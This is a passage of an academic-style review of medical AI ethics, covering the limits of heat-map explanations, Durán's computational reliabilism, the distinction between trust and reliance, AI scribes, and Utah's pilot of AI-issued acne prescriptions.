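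In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly consider current methods unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. Oakden-Rayner also co-wrote the hip-fracture study. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations are better suited to auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases.

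Later reviews describe how heat maps can fail. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) reports that in recordings of the heart's electrical activity, harmless noise or a slight movement of an electrode can drastically shift the highlighted area without changing the diagnosis. Unless the network really did base its diagnosis on different features each time, at least one of the two maps must be a poor guide to what produced it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports that heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks and traces left by a particular scanner.

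In the second kind of failure, the explanation is accurate but the network is at fault. The pen mark in the SHAP example earned 30 points because the network responded to it, so a map that highlights the mark is correct. An auditor who sees many such maps can discover the fault, which supports Ghassemi's recommendation. But a doctor looking at one patient's map may see colour near the lung and take it for a sign of disease.

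Evidence also supports heat maps. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes a system for diabetic retinopathy whose maps pointed to lesions such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. Clinicians could compare the highlighted spots with what they saw themselves. On chest X-rays, however, such maps do not always match the site of disease, according to the same review.

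Ursin's papers do not answer Rudin's objection. The 2022 paper does not discuss these methods, and the 2023 paper treats their faults as problems that sharper maps and added text could fix. But a sharp map with fluent text can still misstate what the network did. An appendix to the 2023 paper quotes a definition that requires an explanation to be both comprehensible and "an accurate proxy of the decision maker", but the paper does not apply the accuracy requirement to the methods it recommends.

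A false explanation can be worse than none when a patient is deciding whether to consent. A patient who agrees to surgery after hearing that the computer detected a shadow, when a pen mark was the deciding factor, has been misinformed about the evidence. Ursin's rule against deceiving patients would require the doctor to say that a heat map is an estimate of what influenced the system. A highlighted shadow can give the patient a medical reason for surgery only if the doctor examines it and recognises a tumour, and that reason comes from the doctor's judgement rather than from the map.

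### Effects on doctors and the cost in accuracy

Explanations that are sometimes false might still be useful if they helped doctors catch more errors, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experiments suggesting that explanations may not make people more likely to follow an AI system and may even make its wrong predictions harder to recognise. The review of heart recordings warns that doctors may accept a wrong result because an appealing graphic comes with it. It adds that regulators increasingly want proof from prospective trials that explanations make clinicians' diagnoses more accurate.

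According to *Explainable AI in medicine* (2025), studies that test explanations with medical experts are still largely at the research or prototype stage. In some, radiologists judge whether a heat map looks plausible, which has the same weakness as the hip-fracture ratings. A better test would give doctors correct and incorrect AI results, with explanations for only some of them, and count how often the doctors rejected each kind. Both counts are needed because an explanation that makes doctors suspicious of everything is no help. Until trials of this kind show a benefit, the 2022 paper's claim that explicability prevents harm remains a reasonable hypothesis.

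Rudin's alternative avoids false explanations but raises the question of accuracy again. The 2023 paper claims that such models perform worse, but its only example is the nearest-neighbour model for detecting cancer, which dates from 2012. It gives no figures, and one old, simple design cannot show what newer interpretable models can do. Rudin thinks such models could replace black boxes in some areas of healthcare and computer vision, but whether they would succeed at any particular task remains open. IDx-DR uses detectors that look for separate signs of disease, which suggests that designers also have options between a fully interpretable model and a single opaque network.

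Interpretable and opaque models have to be compared on each task, using the same images. If an interpretable model found as many lung cancers as the opaque one, with no more false alarms, London could not defend the opaque model on grounds of accuracy, and a hospital could give patients the highest level of explanation without making diagnosis less accurate. If it found fewer, Ursin and his co-authors would have to say how many more missed cancers they would accept in exchange for an explanation.

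## Trust, reliability and the physician as intermediary

A hospital that has only an opaque system for reading lung X-rays still needs a reason to believe the system's results. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that tests and a good track record can provide that reason, a view he calls computational reliabilism. Ursin and his co-authors adopt much of this view in their 2025 paper on trust, but they worry about how much it leaves to the doctor.

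### Durán's case for relying on opaque systems

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed the view for computer simulations. A simulation runs through far more steps than a person could check, so nobody could justifiably believe its results if that required checking every step. Durán and Formanek therefore draw on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make the next cup good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a result because a reliable simulation produced it.

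Goldman does not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources:

- verification and validation: the program correctly solves the equations behind it, and its results match observations;
- robustness analysis: different models of the same thing give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
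- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One modelled individuals and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions and modelled travel between them. The two simulations gave very close dates for the epidemic's peak, which suggests that the timing was not a quirk of either model. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert opinion, but they have no measure of how much each source adds.

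Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the view to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that its reliability gives staff good reason to believe a dose is right, even if nobody can say how the system arrived at it. They doubt that an after-the-fact explanation would give staff a better reason. A second program that explains the first is opaque too, so staff would need a reason to believe the explanation.

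This objection does not apply to models that people can interpret from the start, which Rudin prefers. Durán and Jongsma suspect that such models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but give no evidence. They are also inconsistent about transparency. They state in their abstract that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

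A system can be right about most patients and still be wrong in about half of its alarms, like IDx-DR in the example of 1,000 patients. A doctor would therefore be wrong to believe every referral just because the device is usually right. The doctor needs evidence that the device is reliable for that kind of result, in patients like their own. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this, since they note that Watson for Oncology, a system that advises on cancer treatment, differed in reliability between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

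### From belief to action

Durán and Jongsma argue that being justified in believing a result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and want to be safe, but they disagree about which risk is worse. More accurate predictions would help, but someone would still have to weigh the two harms.

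The doctor also has to find out what the patient wants. A system that ranks treatments by how long they prolong life may poorly serve a patient who would rather suffer less. Durán and Jongsma blame this on the lack of choice, not on the system's opacity. They want such systems to offer several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each. The doctor should then explain what each would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm. Ursin, by contrast, thinks a patient facing surgery should be able to learn why the system produced its result.

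Critics object that doctors cannot be responsible for results they cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. But a scanner produces an image for the doctor to read, whereas a diagnostic system produces a conclusion. The comparison is therefore a good argument for holding doctors responsible for choosing and operating a system, but a weaker one for holding them responsible for errors in its conclusions that they had no means of noticing.

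### Why reliance is not trust

In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) agree that evidence can show an AI system to be reliable, but deny that this makes it trustworthy. In their example, people rely on a car to start in the morning because it started yesterday. If they lend it to a friend, they trust the friend to return it, because people ought to return what they borrow. Some philosophers say that trust adds to reliance a belief in the other's goodwill, while others say it adds a belief that the other has made a commitment. An AI system has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so Buhr and colleagues conclude that people can only rely on it, although its use by particular people in a particular setting can appear trustworthy.

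The conclusion depends on which theory of trust one accepts. Buhr and colleagues mention in a footnote that some theories treat trust as a judgement about risk and do not separate it from reliance. Other philosophers have widened the concept. Mariarosaria Taddeo proposes an "e-trust" based on how often a system has succeeded, which Buhr and colleagues regard as reliance. Georg Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI by arguing that these systems carry the intentions of their makers. Trust based on the makers' intentions is arguably trust in the makers, which brings this view closer to that of the 2025 paper.

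Buhr and colleagues also argue that a patient can discuss a diagnosis with a doctor, while an AI system only presents its result. This is true of IDx-DR but not of a chatbot, which answers objections and offers reasons, good or bad. Their case against trusting chatbots therefore has to rest on chatbots' lack of goodwill and commitment.

A critic could accept the distinction between trust and reliability but reply that reliability is what matters. A patient with skin cancer needs a system that finds it, whether or not the system means well. This seems right for a hospital choosing between two systems. But patients can rarely judge the evidence of reliability themselves, so they have to trust someone else's judgment.

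### The matrix

To work out what a doctor or patient would have to check, Buhr and colleagues use three of Durán's four indicators: verification and validation (labelled "reliability and validatability" in the matrix), robustness, and implementation history. They leave out expert knowledge because it concerns the people who use a system rather than the system itself. They apply each indicator to five aspects of how the system handles knowledge, which gives a matrix of fifteen questions.

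The paper does not fill in the matrix for a particular system. For software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the row on reliability and validatability might look like this:

| Aspect | Question in the matrix | What a dermatologist could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Is it appropriate for the task? | Did the training images include skin like that of my patients? |
| Representation of knowledge | Is it accurate? | Do the borders and structures it marks match what I see? |
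| Management of knowledge | Does the system work on data beyond its training set? | Does it work with my camera? |
| Inference methods | How does it reach its results? | Which features of a mole raise the risk score? |
| Reasoning and decision-making | Are its conclusions correct? | Do tissue samples confirm the melanomas it reports? |

Durán and Formanek, writing about simulations, used "robustness" to mean that several different models agree. The matrix applies the term to medicine, where it means that one system performs consistently across data sets and conditions. This second sense is more useful to a clinic, but it overlaps with validation, and both indicators include the question about data beyond the training set.

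### Three cases

The melanoma system highlights areas of skin according to their risk, and the doctor decides. Buhr and colleagues think the doctor can assess all three indicators here, tell the patient what the system does, and perhaps gain the patient's trust by using good technology competently.

The authors probably expect too much of one doctor. A mole that both the doctor and the system consider harmless is usually not removed, so a missed melanoma may go unnoticed for a long time. One dermatologist also sees too few melanomas to tell a better system from a worse one. If she sees 20 a year, a system that misses 5% of them will miss one on average, and a system that misses 10% will miss two. Someone therefore has to pool results from many clinics, even for the case that the authors regard as unproblematic.

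In the second case, a system examines brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's dementia and predicts how the disease will progress. A doctor can judge whether the prediction is plausible, but must wait to see whether it is correct. Buhr and colleagues therefore think that validation is possible only to a limited extent, but that robustness and implementation history can be assessed. They ask whether a doctor should have to take a "leap of faith" in such important decisions.

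The delay matters less than they suggest. Researchers can run the system on scans taken ten years ago and compare its predictions with what happened to those patients. On Durán's view, good results would justify believing a new prediction now, if today's patients and scanners are similar enough. But a new system has no record of use in clinics, and where outcomes take years to appear, that record will take years to build. This makes it hard to understand why they judge implementation history favourably.

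The third case is a psychotherapy chatbot that a doctor recommends to a patient already in treatment, and that works largely without the doctor. Buhr and colleagues argue that nobody can validate it by looking at single replies, because therapy is a long process, and that success with one patient does not predict success with another. The doctor can assess only whether its answers are plausible. Buhr and colleagues count this under implementation history, although the plausibility of an answer does not show how well the chatbot has worked in the past.

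Patients also respond differently to antidepressants, so researchers compare average results in large groups. They could test a chatbot the same way. Like a drug trial, such a test would not tell a doctor whether the chatbot will help a particular patient. The authors are more convincing about the doctor's position. A patient may blame the doctor who recommended the chatbot if it fails, and may come to prefer the chatbot to the doctor if it succeeds.

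### The reliability gap

Buhr and colleagues call the situation in the second and third cases a reliability gap. Patients cannot check the system themselves and rely on it because their doctor does. But the doctor cannot check it either and has to depend on developers, regulators and the hospital. The patient's trust in the doctor then replaces evidence about the system that the doctor does not have. If the system fails, the patient may lose trust in a doctor who did nothing wrong. The more opaque and autonomous the system is, the more depends on this trust, and Buhr and colleagues fear that this will overburden doctors.

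Doctors are in a similar position with drugs, since they do not repeat the trials themselves. We should therefore distinguish a system that this doctor cannot check from one that nobody has checked. A published evaluation and tests at the hospital can give the doctor good reasons to rely on a system she cannot check herself. If nobody has checked it, she has no such reasons to pass on, and trust cannot replace them. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, extend Durán's theory in this direction by arguing that assessing reliability depends on who is relying on the system and what is at stake, and that it typically requires institutions to divide the work. This would relieve the doctor of much of the burden that worries Buhr and colleagues.

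Studies of patients support the idea that trust in AI depends on trust in the doctor. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports interviews in which good experiences with health professionals were a precondition for trusting AI, and participants wanted professionals to be accountable. But doctors who use AI can lose trust. AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which more than 1,200 people rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic when the advertisement mentioned that the doctor used AI.

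The effect may be smaller in practice, since an advertisement is a poor substitute for a doctor one has known for years. But it is still awkward for Ursin, who wants doctors always to disclose their use of AI. He could answer that trust which depends on concealment is not worth protecting. How doctors disclose their use of AI may also matter. In a study using written scenarios, Schaffernak and co-authors (2026) found that participants considered AI more acceptable when it supported the analysis rather than the decision, or when the doctor visibly decided independently.

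### Whether explanations create trust

In the white papers that Ursin, Timmermann and Steger analysed, radiologists gave building trust as one reason for wanting explicable AI. An EU-appointed expert group likewise called explicability "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust". In 2025 Ursin and his co-authors remarked that, ironically, people would not need to trust a fully explicable system, because they need trust only where they cannot see for themselves.

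The remark goes too far, because a doctor can understand exactly how a nearest-neighbour model works and still not know how many cancers it misses, and the patient still has to trust the doctor to use it well. The two claims fit together better if "trust" means trust in the doctor. An explanation that helps a doctor notice a wrong result gives the patient a better reason to trust that doctor, as Buhr and colleagues describe in the melanoma case. This works only if the explanation accurately describes how the system works, which heat maps do not guarantee.

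### What Ursin asks of physicians

In Ursin's papers, doctors have more obligations than patients, who may decline explanations. Doctors should know what data the developers used to train the system and where it performs poorly, because otherwise nobody can warn the affected patients. Doctors should also have access to the reasons for a result so they can defend or contest it, and they remain responsible for what happens next.

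Durán and Jongsma agree that doctors must learn the limits of the systems they use, but do not think doctors need the reasons for each result. *Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics* (2025), a German study of experiences in radiology and pathology, takes a middle position. Its authors think that someone who trusts technology blindly can hardly meet the knowledge requirement for responsibility. In their view, doctors should generally be able to trace how a result came about, but hospitals should examine for which tasks this is necessary and helpful. They also suggest using product liability to make developers more responsible, which would suit cases where the doctor could not have noticed the error.

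Ursin has continued to work on the doctor's role, according to Hannover Medical School's list of his publications. One 2025 paper is about metaphors and the assignment of responsibility in digital radiology, and another is about simulated empathy when language models help to obtain consent for surgery. A 2026 commentary is about the humanisation of conversational AI.

*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026) examines software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note. The doctor edits the draft and remains responsible for it. In one study the paper cites, burnout among clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with such a scribe, but this before-and-after comparison had no control group. In another study, which had a control group, scribes did not significantly reduce the time doctors spent on notes after hours.

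Ursin and Salloch see a reliability gap here too, because it becomes unclear who accounts for a note's wording and omissions. The gap should be narrower than with a brain scan, since the doctor heard the conversation and can check the note against memory, though a busy doctor may not. Scribes can also insert standard passages about examinations that never took place. Ursin and Salloch warn that doctors could become passive editors and lose the habit of thinking a case through while writing it down. They recommend that the software ask doctors to confirm or refine the main conclusions instead of filling them in. This would protect the doctor's judgement but take back some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

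### A test case: acne prescriptions in Utah

All these papers assume that a doctor stands between the system and the patient. This is beginning to change in Utah, where an AI system from Nolla Health is now allowed to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

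Ursin's papers predate the pilot, so applying them to it requires inference. His criteria of invasiveness, reversibility and quality of life suggest that patients need relatively little explanation beyond disclosure, since a cream is not invasive and a patient can usually stop using it. For Durán, the staged review would be a sensible way to build a track record. But if physicians found no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. Agreement with a physician also does not show that the treatment worked, so someone would have to follow up the patients to find out.

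The doctor's role changes more than the risk does. In the first stage, a physician can contest a prescription before the patient uses it, as Ursin requires. In the second, the physician can only correct it afterwards, and in the third, most patients receive a prescription that no physician has looked at. Onder and colleagues point out that trust in medicine has traditionally developed through repeated contact over time. A patient in the pilot may have no such relationship with the physician who reviews the sample. That patient has to trust the company and the state of Utah instead, and they would have to take on most of the duties Ursin assigns to the doctor, such as knowing the system's limits and answering for its mistakes.
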